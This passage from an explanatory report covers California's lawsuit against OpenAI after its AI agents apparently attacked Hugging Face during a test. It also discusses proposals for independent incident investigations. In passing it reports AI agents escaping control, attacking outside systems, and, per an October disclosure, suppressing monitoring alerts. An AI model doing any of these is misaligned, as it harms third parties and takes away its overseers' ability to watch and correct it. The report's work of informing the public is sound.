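Some critics want the law to require outside investigations once an incident passes a set level of severity. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and decides for itself what to publish. Investigators would then not need to stay on good terms with the company. They would also need their own funding, since few nonprofits could have paid for $400,000 of computing in six days. As a smaller first step, developers could agree on standard terms before the next incident, including who sets the scope and who resolves disputes over redactions.

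### California's lawsuit

Schneier asked in August why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main federal computer-crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. The obstacle is probably intent, since Morris deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

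California chose a civil suit instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he considers a public nuisance under state law. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Unlike SB 53's clause on loss of control, a nuisance claim can cover a danger to the public even though nobody was injured.

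Bonta began investigating after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The June alert and the July outage may help him argue this. He also described the intrusion as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other developers have disclosed escapes by their agents, but those disclosures do not show whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

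The suit could make companies more cautious about publishing such reports. Boone writes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that disclosing problems increases their legal risk. But a company that promises safety while keeping quiet about problems could face the same accusation of misleading the public.

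The case, filed in mid-November, is unlikely to reach trial for many months, and its claims remain allegations. If it goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records and its staff to testify under oath. Those staff could include the people who decided on 27 June to let the test continue. METR's researchers had no mandate to assess that decision.
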